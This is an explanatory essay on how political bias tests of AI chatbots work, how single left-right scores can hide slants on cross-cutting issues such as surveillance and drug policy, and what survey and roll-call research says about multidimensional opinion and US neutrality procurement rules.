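# Political issues that left-right bias tests of AI models miss

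## What left-right bias tests measure and what makes an issue cross-cutting

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then adjust its behaviour, often by having people rate its answers. Language models power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and many people now ask them political questions. Tests of political bias try to find out whether the answers lean to one side, and most treat the two sides as left and right.

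Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* links the left-leaning answers of mainstream chatbots to their training text, much of which comes from Reddit and Wikipedia. Developers can also add a political lean deliberately. In July 2025, Grok's answer to a user was that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic, and in the version he released the next day, the answer was low birth rates.

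Political leans in AI models could affect what readers think. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, cites research in which AI-written messages influenced people's attitudes on gun control and climate action and their decisions about how to allocate a budget. Readers may also check sources less than they used to, since Brookings reports that people are less likely to click on a link when their search returns an AI summary.

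### How the tests work

In the simplest test, a researcher asks the model to choose an option for each statement in a questionnaire written for people, then scores the answers as if a person had given them. Brookings gave seven chatbots the Political Compass test, an online quiz with an economic and a social axis, and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that places people on one scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

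Other researchers compare a model with voters, legislators or parties whose views are on record. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology had six models write about 148,000 texts, covering 77 kinds of writing task and 107 issues, such as nationalising schools and cutting taxes. The team labelled each text positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal it discussed and compared the labels with the parties' campaign positions. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

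Graded tests start from requests that a user might make, and a human or another language model scores the replies. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five US states asked it the same election questions from their own accounts. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). That scale suits questions about Senate candidates, but it would work less well on government surveillance, where an answer could argue hard for one view and still score zero because neither party is identified with that view.

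### Axis, dimension and party gap

The left-right axis is a single line on which researchers place people, parties or answers, from left (liberal, in US usage) to right (conservative). It summarizes political views well when a person's view on taxes helps predict their view on guns or abortion. When views on one set of issues don't predict views on another, researchers need a second dimension, or independent line of disagreement, to describe them.

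The party gap is the difference between the shares of two parties' supporters, or legislators, who take a given side. If 85% of one party's supporters and 20% of the other's favour a measure, the gap is 65 points. If the parties are also the same size, someone who knows only which party a person supports can guess their answer correctly about four times in five. A cross-cutting issue is one on which people disagree but party or left-right position explains little about who takes which side. With shares of 52% and 48%, the gap is 4 points, and guessing from party is hardly better than a coin toss. Most issues fall between these two cases, so being cross-cutting is a matter of degree.

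A small party gap does not by itself make an issue cross-cutting. The invented figures in this table show how three quite different situations can produce nearly the same gap.

| Kind of issue | Party A in favour | Party B in favour | Party gap (points) | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 85% | 20% | 65 | 90% |
| Cross-cutting | 52% | 48% | 4 | 90% |
| Nearly everyone agrees | 96% | 94% | 2 | 95% |
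| No settled view | 51% | 49% | 2 | 50% |

When nearly everyone agrees on an issue, such as whether a town should have a fire brigade, the left-right gap is small because there are no opposing camps. A chatbot that takes the majority's side on such an issue offends almost nobody.

People without a settled view on an issue produce a small gap between the parties by accident. If a survey asks the public a detailed question about how much capital banks should hold, many people will pick an answer on the spot. If their picks are close to random, both parties will split near fifty-fifty, as they would on a real cross-cutting issue. Asking the same people again some months later distinguishes the two cases, because random answers match the earlier ones only about half the time.

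The table leaves out how much interest an issue attracts because interest has no bearing on the gap. Both obscure and well-known issues can be partisan or cross-cutting. Few Americans follow the import quotas on sugar, for example, and those who do may or may not divide by party. Interest does affect how much a slanted answer matters and to how many people.

### Three patterns of cross-cutting disagreement

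The simplest kind of cross-cutting issue divides both parties internally. One example is whether a city should let developers build apartment blocks among single-family houses. Some people on the left support building because they want cheaper rents, while others fear that new buildings will push out poorer residents. On the right, some defend an owner's freedom to build, while others want to keep the suburb as it is. A chatbot that always argued for building would agree with some people in each party and disagree with others.

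Sometimes the far left and the far right vote together against the middle. In May 2023 the US House of Representatives passed a deal to raise the limit on federal borrowing by 314 votes to 117. The opponents were 71 Republicans, many of whom wanted deeper spending cuts, and 46 Democrats, many of whom objected to the cuts and to new work requirements for food aid. Left-right position does help to predict a vote like this one, but distance from the centre matters much more than direction. Such votes are a particular problem for any test that treats the centre as neutral, because here the centre is one of the two camps. Stanford HAI makes the more general point that no position on the political spectrum is neutral, since moderate opinions are political too.

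Party leaders can also agree with each other while many voters in both parties dissent. In the 2016 British referendum, the Conservative prime minister and the Labour leader both backed staying in the European Union, but about six in ten Conservative voters and more than a third of Labour voters chose to leave. The gap between the parties was modest, and guessing a voter's choice from which of the two parties they supported would have been right about six times in ten. A test that compares a model's answers with party positions, as the Swedish one does, cannot detect this kind of dissent. If every party supports a policy, a model that supports it too looks unremarkable, however many voters object.

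Real issues can combine these patterns. In the US Congress, members of both parties oppose surveillance powers, but much of the opposition often comes from those furthest to the left and right.

### Expressed positions and equal service

Tests often conflate which positions a model expresses with whether it serves users of opposing views equally well. For example, one user might want a speech arguing that police should need a warrant to buy phone location data, and another might want a speech against the requirement. A model could write both speeches well but favour the warrant whenever it is asked for its opinion. Another model could decline to give an opinion but write a strong speech for one user and a weak one for the other. A questionnaire would detect only the first model's opinion, while a comparison of the speeches would detect only the second model's unequal help.

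Some developers distinguish between kinds of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists several, including "personal political expression", where the model presents political opinions as its own, and "asymmetric coverage", where the model is selective in what it emphasizes. In two other forms, the model dismisses the user's viewpoint or echoes and amplifies it.

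Anthropic focuses on whether its model serves users on opposing sides of an issue equally well. Its testers use paired prompts, two requests on the same issue from opposing sides, and check whether the model responds differently to them. The company's stated aim is for Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", according to *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025). This kind of test can only find unequal treatment between sides that its designers thought to pair. According to *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025), one prompt in each pair shows a left-leaning preference, which suggests that the designers chose the sides along the left-right axis.

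Refusals complicate both measurements. Gemini declined every question on the two quizzes that Brookings used, so the researchers learned nothing about its positions. A refusal to fill in a quiz also doesn't show how the model would treat two users who each wanted help with an argument.

### Why governments and companies ask for neutrality

The demand for neutrality in the United States grew out of a partisan complaint. President Donald Trump and other conservatives have accused chatbots of bias against them, as Rozen and Godoy (2026) note in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. Companies have commercial reasons to respond, since Roytburg reports that developers face new federal purchasing rules and that a complaint of bias can become a business risk. Anthropic was under more pressure than most because the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had publicly accused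 it of pushing liberal ideology. But the company has trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, so the federal rules cannot fully explain its efforts. A left-right test is the obvious way to answer a complaint that a product favours one party.

The main official text is the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), which Trump signed on July 23, 2025. "Woke" is a mostly disparaging word for progressive views on race and gender. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments"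 into a model's outputs unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

The order's definitions section does not define "neutral", "nonpartisan" or "ideological", and the order does not mention a left-right axis, liberals and conservatives, or either party by name. Read literally, its ban is wider than a left-right test. A developer who deliberately and secretly tuned a model to favour drug prohibition or broad surveillance powers would be encoding an ideological judgment, even though the view has supporters in both parties. The ban is also narrower in one respect, because it covers only what developers do intentionally. A lean that a model picked up from its training text without the developer intending it would seem to fall outside the ban, however large the lean.

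However, DEI is the only dogma the order names, and its three examples of failure are all conservative complaints about race and gender: an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and a model that would not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A vendor who wants to show compliance has good reason to begin with topics like these, and little in the order would prompt anyone to check surveillance or drug policy.

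Trump left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. In December 2025 its director, Vought (2025), repeated the neutrality principle in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* but dropped the words "such as DEI". He required agencies to write the principles into new contracts and to collect basic documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies that want more assurance can ask for the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". That test checks whether a model serves opposing sides equally, while the principle mainly concerns judgments built into the model's answers. The memo does not specify the topics or the opposing sides. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors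 evaluate themselves. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the director extends it.

The latest guidance under the order, a Pentagon memo of October 20, 2026, leaves the two principles unchanged. In it, procurement chief John Tenaglia told acquisition leaders that compliance is mandatory and supplied templates for soliciting bids and writing contracts. The templates ask vendors for documents that demonstrate compliance, and each part of the department can adapt the language to the risk of a given purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

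Outside procurement, the FTC (Federal Trade Commission), which handles consumer protection, proposed a policy in July 2026 under which companies that distort a system's outputs to serve undisclosed "ideological objectives" could be deceiving consumers. Like the order, the proposal focuses on what a company intends and whether it discloses that intent.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has moved away from the order's wording. Its new contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Commenters had objected to the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency removed most uses of it, along with the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments".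 Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". That wording would let an agency test for a slant on surveillance or drug policy.

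## How a single score can hide a one-sided model

A federal agency could ask a model about surveillance and drug policy and still miss a slant, because many tests combine the answers into a single left-right score. A test might ask whether marijuana should be legal, whether the law should limit when police can stop people, whether people should be free to own guns, and whether universities should have fewer rules about speech. The designer scores an answer −1 if it takes the left's usual position, +1 if it takes the right's, and 0 if it treats the two evenly. Model A always treats both sides evenly. Model B always takes the side of individual liberty, which is the left's position on marijuana and police stops but the right's on guns and campus speech, so both models get a total score of 0.

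| Question | Position that favours liberty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal marijuana | Left (−1) | 0 | −1 |
| Limits on police stops | Left (−1) | 0 | −1 |
| Freedom to own guns | Right (+1) | 0 | +1 |
| Fewer campus speech rules | Right (+1) | 0 | +1 |
| **Left-right average** | | **0** | **0** |
| **Answers that favour liberty** | | **0 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

Both models average 0, so both look neutral. But someone who thinks public safety and order often justify restrictions would find that Model B argues against their view on all four questions.

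### The ideal point model

The formula behind many left-right scores comes from the study of roll-call votes, which record the choice of each member of a legislature. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, use it to estimate legislators' positions from their votes. The probability that a legislator votes yes on a bill is

P(yes) = F(b·x − a)

Here x is the legislator's ideal point, or position on the left-right axis, with negative numbers on the left and positive numbers on the right. The function F turns any number into a probability, which is 50% at zero, close to 100% for large positive numbers and close to 0% for large negative ones. The higher the bill's difficulty, a, the less likely everyone is to vote yes. The bill's discrimination, b, is how strongly the vote depends on left-right position. Both names come from educational testing, where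 the same formula describes pupils answering exam questions and x is a pupil's ability.

Suppose a is zero and F is the logistic function, a common choice. If b is 2, a legislator at +1 has an 88% chance of voting yes and a legislator at −1 has a 12% chance. If b is 0.1, the chances are about 52% and 48%, so the issue is cross-cutting.

Clinton and colleagues derive the formula from a simple account of voting. Each bill leads to an outcome at point y on the axis if it passes and at point n if it fails. Legislators prefer the outcome with the smaller squared distance from their own position, apart from random error with a spread of s. Subtracting one squared distance from the other gives b = 2(y − n)/s and a = (y² − n²)/s.

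So b can be close to zero for two reasons. The outcomes may have nearly the same left-right position, as when a bill would greatly restrict surveillance without moving policy to the left or right. Or the random error may be large, as when people have no settled view. It is impossible to determine from b alone which reason applies.

In the US Congress, votes with no detectable link to the axis are rare. Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, found that b was distinguishable from zero in 446 of 486 Senate votes from 1997 and 1998. Most of the other 40 were lopsided votes, not close ones that split both parties. Clinton and colleagues got a similar result for the House of 1999–2000, with 1,007 of 1,073 votes. However, with hundreds of members voting, the method can detect a link to left-right position that is too weak to be much use for predicting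 who votes which way.

### How a test loses an issue

The simplest reason a test misses an issue is that it doesn't ask about it. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) applied the exam formula to language models' answers to 105 political statements on economic and social conservatism, including taxation, gun rights and immigration. The researchers acknowledge that they did not target other dimensions, such as foreign policy, so a consistent slant for or against military intervention would probably not have affected their results.

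A designer may also ask about an issue and then drop the question because it has low discrimination, which exam designers treat as a fault. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) describes a simple measure of discrimination, the correlation between people's scores on one question and their scores on the whole test, and notes that a question with a low value might have to be removed. This makes sense in a maths exam, where such a question may be badly worded or may test something other than maths. But applying the same rule to a left-right questionnaire will tend to remove the cross-cutting issues, because answers to them correlate only weakly with the overall score.

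Keeping the question makes little difference if the designer uses the formula to calculate the score. With the logistic function, each answer's weight is proportional to its question's b, so an answer to a question with a b of 0.1 counts a twentieth as much as an answer to a question with a b of 2.

The same thing can happen when researchers score text. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) estimated US senators' positions from the words in their speeches. In speeches about guns, "background checks" indicated a position on the left and "constitutional rights" one on the right. A word that senators use equally often whatever their position has a discrimination of zero. Suppose that opponents of surveillance in both parties talk about warrants and its supporters in both parties talk about terrorism. Those words would clearly show a speaker's position on surveillance but would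 hardly affect the left-right score.

Low discrimination can help test designers find issues that a left-right scale misses. Jackman suggests that when the discrimination estimate, b, is close to zero for many votes, researchers should consider adding a second dimension and examine those votes to work out what it represents. Test designers would first need to rule out bad wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares discrimination estimates for the same maths questions when language models answer them in different languages. The correlation between languages averaged only 0.10. If translating a maths problem can change b that much, a low value for one question about surveillance is weak evidence that the whole issue cuts across left and right.

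Averaging can hide a slant even when every question has high discrimination, as all four in the example might. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) illustrates this with a hypothetical voter who has an extreme liberal view on one issue and an extreme conservative view on another, and a legislator who has mildly conservative views on both. A scale built from yes-or-no answers rates the voter as a moderate and the legislator as an extremist. Broockman also surveyed Americans on 12 issues, with seven policy options for each, and found that people with middling ideology scores were no more likely than others to choose moderate policies. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) also warns about reducing opinion to one dimension.

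Averaging also gives developers an incentive to add bias. If a model leans left on health care and welfare, its developer could bring the score to zero by making it lean right on policing and abortion. Users would then get slanted answers on four issues instead of two, even though the score had improved. Broockman gives a similar example of a politician who votes with the majority of constituents on all five issues before the legislature. Because each constituent holds a mix of liberal and conservative views, the politician could get a score closer to theirs by voting against the majority on any two.

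To average the answers, the designer has to label each one left or right, and on some issues neither label fits well. Limits on police stops could count as left-wing because the left more often campaigns for them, or as right-wing because they restrain the state. With the right-wing label, Model B's average rises from 0 to +0.5, even though its answers haven't changed. A simple average gives every question full weight, however poorly its label fits. The ideal point model is less vulnerable to this problem because researchers can estimate b from the data, and b will be near zero if the label doesn't fit.

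Tests with paired prompts require a similar decision about who the two sides are. Suppose one prompt asks for a Democratic case for renewing a surveillance law and the other asks for a Republican one. A model could write both equally well and get full marks, then write a weak argument for a user who wants the law to lapse. The test would miss this because it compares two arguments for renewal, when the actual dispute is between the law's supporters and its opponents.

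The choice of respondents can have the same effect. Wachter and colleagues estimated each question's discrimination from the answers of two original models and four versions they had trained on either liberal or conservative material. A question that divides liberals had little chance of standing out in this sample, because the researchers had not trained models to represent different liberal camps.

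### Why the variance of the answers does not help

Some researchers look at the variance of a model's answers, a measure of how spread out they are, as well as the average. Variance distinguishes Model B from Model A, whose answers are all 0, because a model with strong opinions in both directions should have more varied answers than one with no opinions. But many questionnaires force a choice between two options, and then the variance adds no information beyond the average.

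If every answer is +1 or −1, every squared answer is 1, so the average of the squares is also 1. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Writing m for the average answer,

variance = 1 − m²

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses variance to measure the inconsistency of 43 models. Anyone can calculate this variance from a model's average alone. A model that averages 0 always has a variance of 1, and a model that averages 0.5 always has a variance of 0.75.

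The next table adds two models to the example. Model C always favours restrictions, and Model D has no pattern.

| Model | Marijuana | Police stops | Guns | Campus speech | Average | Variance | Answers that favour liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| D | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |

Models B and C disagree on every question, and Model D may have answered at random, but all three have the same average and the same variance. With a finer answer scale, the variance would also partly reflect how strong the answers are. It would still not depend on which answer belongs to which question, so it could not distinguish Model B from Model C.

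### How to find a second dimension

Researchers have to examine how answers to different questions correlate across many respondents, whether people or models, to tell a coherent set of views from a random mixture. If supporters of legal marijuana are more likely to favour gun ownership than other people with the same left-right position, liberty may be a dimension of its own. If they aren't, Model B's four answers are more likely to be a coincidence or a set of unrelated opinions.

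A conservative who supports abortion rights in a survey may mean it or may have misread the question. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) point out in *Moderates* that researchers can't tell a real view from this kind of random error with only one round of answers. As with unsettled views, the remedy is to ask the same people again.

Broockman asked 515 people the same questions two months apart. The correlation between their earlier and later answers averaged 0.56 on the same issue but only 0.13 between different issues. If people had a single ideology hidden by noise, the two figures should have been about equally low. Many of the opinions that don't fit the left-right axis therefore seem to be real. But the low correlation between issues suggests that many of them are separate opinions, not parts of a second ideology.

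When testers repeat a question to a language model, they should also vary the wording, since the model may give identical answers just because they have turned off the randomness in its output.

When views on several issues do go together, a two-dimensional model can represent them:

P(yes) = F(b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂ − a)

Let x₁ be left-right position and x₂ be support for liberty. Legal marijuana might have b₁ = −2 and b₂ = 2, while gun ownership has b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 2. If a = 0 and Model B has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the formula gives it an 88% chance of supporting each. A one-dimensional version of the formula that places Model B at 0 gives 50% for each. An issue unrelated to left and right would have a b₁ near zero and a large b₂.

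For tests with right and wrong answers, the usual formula puts language models in one order that applies to every question. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an alternative that also places models and questions on a shared map, where the distance between a model and a question affects the predicted answer. This can show where a particular model departs from the common order. A political test could use the same method to find the questions where a model's answers don't match its overall position.

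A one-dimensional method may give little sign that it has missed something. Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 people with unrelated views in 15 issue areas and analysed their answers with a method that Fowler and colleagues published in 2023. The method wrongly classified three-quarters of them as having views that follow the left-right axis. It also labelled them moderates about twice as often as it did simulated people whose views followed the axis.

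Sometimes different scoring methods disagree, which is a sign that a single score may be misleading. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) reports that two standard one-dimensional methods gave inconsistent positions for two parties in South Korea's National Assembly.

Adding a second dimension makes the results more ambiguous. Researchers using one dimension only have to decide which end to call left, but a second lets them reverse either dimension or swap the two, which gives eight arrangements that fit the votes equally well. Jackman chooses a few votes in advance to define each dimension, so the result depends partly on the researcher's judgment.

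A second dimension also makes it easier to mistake noise for a pattern. For one House with 442 members and 917 votes, Clinton and colleagues count 2,276 unknown quantities in the one-dimensional model and 3,635 in the two-dimensional one. The larger model will fit the existing votes at least as well even if the second dimension is meaningless. Researchers can test whether the dimension is real by hiding some answers, estimating the model from the rest and predicting the hidden ones. A real dimension should improve the predictions. Researchers can also run this test on systems in public use, such as Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts.

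### Letting positions shift by issue

A legislator may follow the party line on most issues but depart sharply from it on one or two. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (Gerrish and Blei, 2012) gives two examples from the House of 2009–10. The ordinary one-dimensional model matched 98% of all votes, but only 83% of those by Baron Hill, an Indiana Democrat, and 80% of those by Ron Paul, a Texas Republican. Hill supported gun rights and was wary of government-run health care, while Paul consistently opposed US involvement in foreign wars. The single score made both men look moderate, much as a single score makes Model B look neutral.

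Gerrish and Blei's solution is to let each legislator's position shift by issue. For a bill about a single issue, the formula becomes

P(yes) = F(b·(x + z) − a)

where z is how far the legislator moves to the left or right on that issue. If a bill is half about tax and half about health, the model adds half of each shift. Software estimates these shares from the bill's text, using 74 issues based on the subject labels that Congress's research service gives to bills. The method also pulls the shifts towards zero, so that most legislators have large ones on only a few issues. This suits members like Hill and Paul. It may suit an issue that reorders the whole legislature less well, because nearly everyone would need a large shift.

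The adjustment can make a big difference on a single roll call. On a resolution honouring AmeriCorps, a national service programme, the ordinary model got 31 of 408 votes wrong and the adjusted model got one wrong.

The overall gains were small. Gerrish and Blei tested the model on withheld votes from both chambers between 1999 and 2010. For the House of 2009–10, the adjustment raised the typical probability the model gave to a member's actual vote from about 92.6% to 92.7%. When they shuffled the issues among the bills at random, the adjusted model's predictions became worse, which indicates that the improvement came from what the bills were about and not just from the model's extra flexibility.

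However, the largest improvements were on procedural votes, such as when Congress should adjourn, where the parties were further apart than usual. The results show that positions shift by issue, but many of the shifts make voting more partisan rather than cutting across party lines.

The method could place Model B at 0 overall, to the left on drugs and policing, and to the right on guns and campus speech. That would distinguish Model B from Model A even if the tester had never thought of liberty as a dimension. But the tester would need several questions on each issue, because a single answer could easily be noise.

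## Surveys of how the public's political views fit together

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that few Americans organise their political views along a left-right axis. He used "constraint" to mean how well a person's view on one issue predicts their views on others. He classed 2.5% of the public as ideologues, who judged politics by some general principle, and another 9% as near-ideologues, based on their answers to open questions about the parties and presidential candidates. On domestic issues, the correlation between answers to different questions averaged 0.53 among candidates for Congress and 0.23 among the public.

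Converse thought that many people had no settled view on many issues, but also that views could fit together in ways that had little to do with left and right. Broockman and Lauderdale cite his example of feelings towards social groups. People who sympathise with Black Americans may take the opposite side from people who are hostile to them on a whole set of issues.

Wattenberg (2019) concludes in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems* that the share of the electorate whose views are constrained by ideology has risen dramatically since then. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026) write in *A political spectrograph* that Americans' party loyalties match their descriptions of themselves as liberal or conservative more closely than at any time in recent history. Researchers disagree about whether a single left-right line now describes most people's views well. If it does, a left-right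 test of a chatbot will miss little of what the public argues about.

### One dimension or several

Treier and Hillygus argue in *The Nature of Political Ideology in the Contemporary Electorate* (2009) that the public's political views vary along several dimensions. They analyzed survey answers with a formula designed for scoring exams, which other researchers use for roll-call votes, and allowed for more than one dimension. Many people were liberal on one dimension and conservative on another, so their views did not fit the single left-right dimension of political rhetoric.

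When surveys asked these people to place themselves on the standard liberal-conservative scale, they tended to choose "moderate" or answer "don't know". Someone who wants both higher taxes on the rich and a ban on abortion has no accurate place on a single line. They may choose the midpoint as an average of their views, and "don't know" may be an honest answer. A researcher who assumes that everyone at the midpoint is a centrist will misread these people's views. Treier and Hillygus also found that ignoring the extra dimensions can lead to wrong predictions about how people vote.

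Hare, Highton and Jones (2021), in *The Space of American Public Opinion*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a method that avoids averaging. They start from how much each pair of people disagrees. With every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the disagreement between persons i and k is

d = Σ (pᵢⱼ − pₖⱼ)²

where pᵢⱼ is person i's answer to question j and the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose that Ann answers 0 and 1 to two questions, Bob answers 1 and 0, and Carol answers 0.5 to both. All three have an average of 0.5, so an averaging method would call all of them moderates. But the disagreement between Ann and Bob is 2, the highest possible, while Carol's disagreement with each of them is only 0.5.

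Software then arranges everyone on a map so that people who disagree more are further apart, much as one could reconstruct a map of a country from the driving distances between its cities. If a single line can't reproduce the disagreements, the map needs more dimensions. Adding a dimension always improves the fit, so Hare and colleagues looked for the number of dimensions beyond which the improvement became small. They also randomly shuffled the answers to each question to check that the real answers fitted better than answers with no structure.

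Hare and colleagues did this with 80 policy questions from a 2012 election survey, 58 from a 2018 survey, and the 12 issues in Broockman's survey. In all three, the improvement levelled off at two or three dimensions. The first dimension separated the two presidential candidates' voters, and the second added very little to predictions of the vote. They conclude that economic and social views are now so closely linked that a single left-right measure approximates both well.

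The left-right axis approximates some people's political views better than others'. Hare and colleagues measured the correlation between support for equality and traditional moral views, two sets of values that the axis is supposed to connect. It was 0.14 among the people who knew least about politics and 0.60 among those who knew most.

There could be many cross-cutting issues despite this evidence. A presidential election is mostly a choice between two people, so views on an issue that splits both candidates' supporters can't predict the vote well, even if people care about the issue. The map also reflects the largest disagreements across all the questions. If one or two of 80 questions concern drugs or the police, an unusual split on them will hardly change anyone's position on the map. Hare and colleagues describe the political scientist James Stimson's view that public opinion has "one-plus"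 dimensions, because two-party politics absorbs all but a few new issues into a single dimension.

A map with few dimensions can also leave out most of what people think. Broockman and Lauderdale divide a person's answer to a question into three parts:

answer = b·(x − a) + v + e

The first part is what the person's left-right position predicts, where a is now the question's cutoff on the axis. The second part, v, is the person's lasting departure from that prediction, such as a conservative's settled support for abortion rights. The last part, e, is noise that changes each time a researcher asks.

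Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan used Broockman's repeated survey to separate people's lasting views on particular issues from noise in their answers. They estimated that left-right ideology accounts for only about 25% of the variation in opinion that lasts over time, and that the rest is specific to individual issues. Standard one-dimensional methods, which don't remove the noise, explain about 30% of the variation in people's answers.

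The two camps may both be right. Two or three dimensions may describe the views that people share with others like them, but leave out most of what an individual believes about a particular issue. A second axis would help a test designer measure only the views that form a pattern across issues.

### How people use the words "liberal" and "conservative"

People may know what the left-right axis means without using it to form their opinions. Sabin-Miller and colleagues compare it to a foreign language, which voters learn because politicians and journalists speak it. They surveyed 508 Americans, chosen to match the population on age, gender, race and party. Each person placed themselves on a scale from −50 (most liberal) to +50 (most conservative), both overall and on 13 issues, and rated how strongly they agreed with 10 policy statements.

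People's overall positions closely matched the average of their positions on the 13 issues, with a correlation of 0.88. The match with the policy statements was looser. Overall position explained 61% of the variation in people's average policy score, and the line that best fitted the data was

policy score = 0.52 × overall position − 8

People who called themselves "very conservative", at about +32, would therefore have an average policy score of about +9, close to the centre. People who called themselves "very liberal", at −32, would score about −25, and someone at 0 would score −8. A tester defining a neutral score would get a different midpoint from the labels people choose than from the policies they support.

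The two measures differed most on global trade and the regulation of companies. When people used the liberal-conservative scale, those on the right placed themselves on the right on these issues too. When they rated actual policies, liberals and conservatives gave fairly similar answers, mostly ones the researchers had coded as liberal. The wording of the question can therefore make an issue look more partisan than it is.

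On several other issues, including abortion and inequality of wealth, liberals mostly agreed with each other while conservatives held a wide range of views. Comparing the parties on such an issue shows a real gap but misses the dispute inside one of them. A chatbot that took the liberal position would also be siding with some conservatives against others.

Participants also placed political statements on the liberal-conservative scale, and they mostly agreed on roughly where each one belonged. Details about the speaker's identity made little difference. This is reassuring for bias tests that rely on human raters, since it suggests that people share an idea of what left and right mean. But raters can agree on where a statement belongs on the scale even if the scale has little to do with the dispute the statement is about.

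In a slightly later working-paper version of the study, Sabin-Miller and colleagues calculated how much each person's positions varied across the 13 issues. The variation was greatest among people who placed themselves near the middle overall. People near either end of the scale have less room to vary, which could explain some of this pattern, but the researchers simulated that effect under three sets of assumptions and it never produced so strong a pattern. Moderates in this sample more often held a mixture of liberal and conservative views than consistently centrist ones, as Treier and Hillygus would expect.

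### Do people with middling scores hold moderate views?

Researchers also disagree about moderates when they calculate people's positions from their answers instead of asking them to label themselves. Broockman found no link between middling scores and support for moderate policies. He also found that on the typical issue, only 18% of people preferred a policy more moderate than both parties' positions.

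Fowler and colleagues (2023) argue that many people with middling scores really are moderates. They analysed about 285,000 responses to surveys from 2010 to 2018, looking for patterns of answers that a moderate would produce. Suppose three questions are ordered by how conservative a person must be to give the conservative answer, from most to least. Someone just left of centre will give liberal answers to the first two and a conservative answer to the third. Giving a conservative answer only to the first question also produces one conservative answer and two liberal ones, but that pattern would not fit any position on the left-right axis.

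The patterns are never so clean in real data, so Fowler and colleagues used a mixture model. They assumed that respondents belong to different types, and used the model to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each type.

| Type of respondent | Probability of answering yes to a question | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Views follow the left-right axis | F(b·(x − a)), which depends on the person's position x | 72.8% |
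| Real views that do not follow the axis | λ, which differs between questions but is the same for everyone of this type | 20.7% |
| Inattentive | 50% for every question | 6.5% |

Broockman and Lauderdale's objection concerns the second row. Because λ is the same for everyone of that type, the type can hold only one group of like-minded people. In the earlier example of invented chatbots, Model B always favours liberty and Model C always favours restrictions. If the λ values suit people who answer like Model B, people who answer like Model C will fit very badly, because the two groups disagree on every question. The mixture model must still assign them a type, so it will often place them near the middle of the left-right type and count people with strong views about liberty as moderates.

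Broockman and Lauderdale showed this happening in a simulation of 2,500 voters whose views had two dimensions. Voters who were liberal on the first and conservative on the second ended up in a different category from voters with the reverse combination, although one dimension described both groups equally badly. The same happened when they mapped the surveys that Fowler and colleagues had used. They also created artificial surveys in which everyone belonged to a single type but the answers to each pair of questions correlated as strongly as in the real surveys. The mixture model still put about the same share of people on the left-right axis. So the 73% figure probably depends mostly on how strongly the answers correlate, and is not a reliable count of people whose views follow the axis.

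When Fowler and colleagues allowed two dimensions in their model, the share of people whose views fitted neither dimension fell. They take this as a sign that public opinion has more structure than their main estimate suggests. Broockman and Lauderdale think it only shows that a more flexible model can fit more people.

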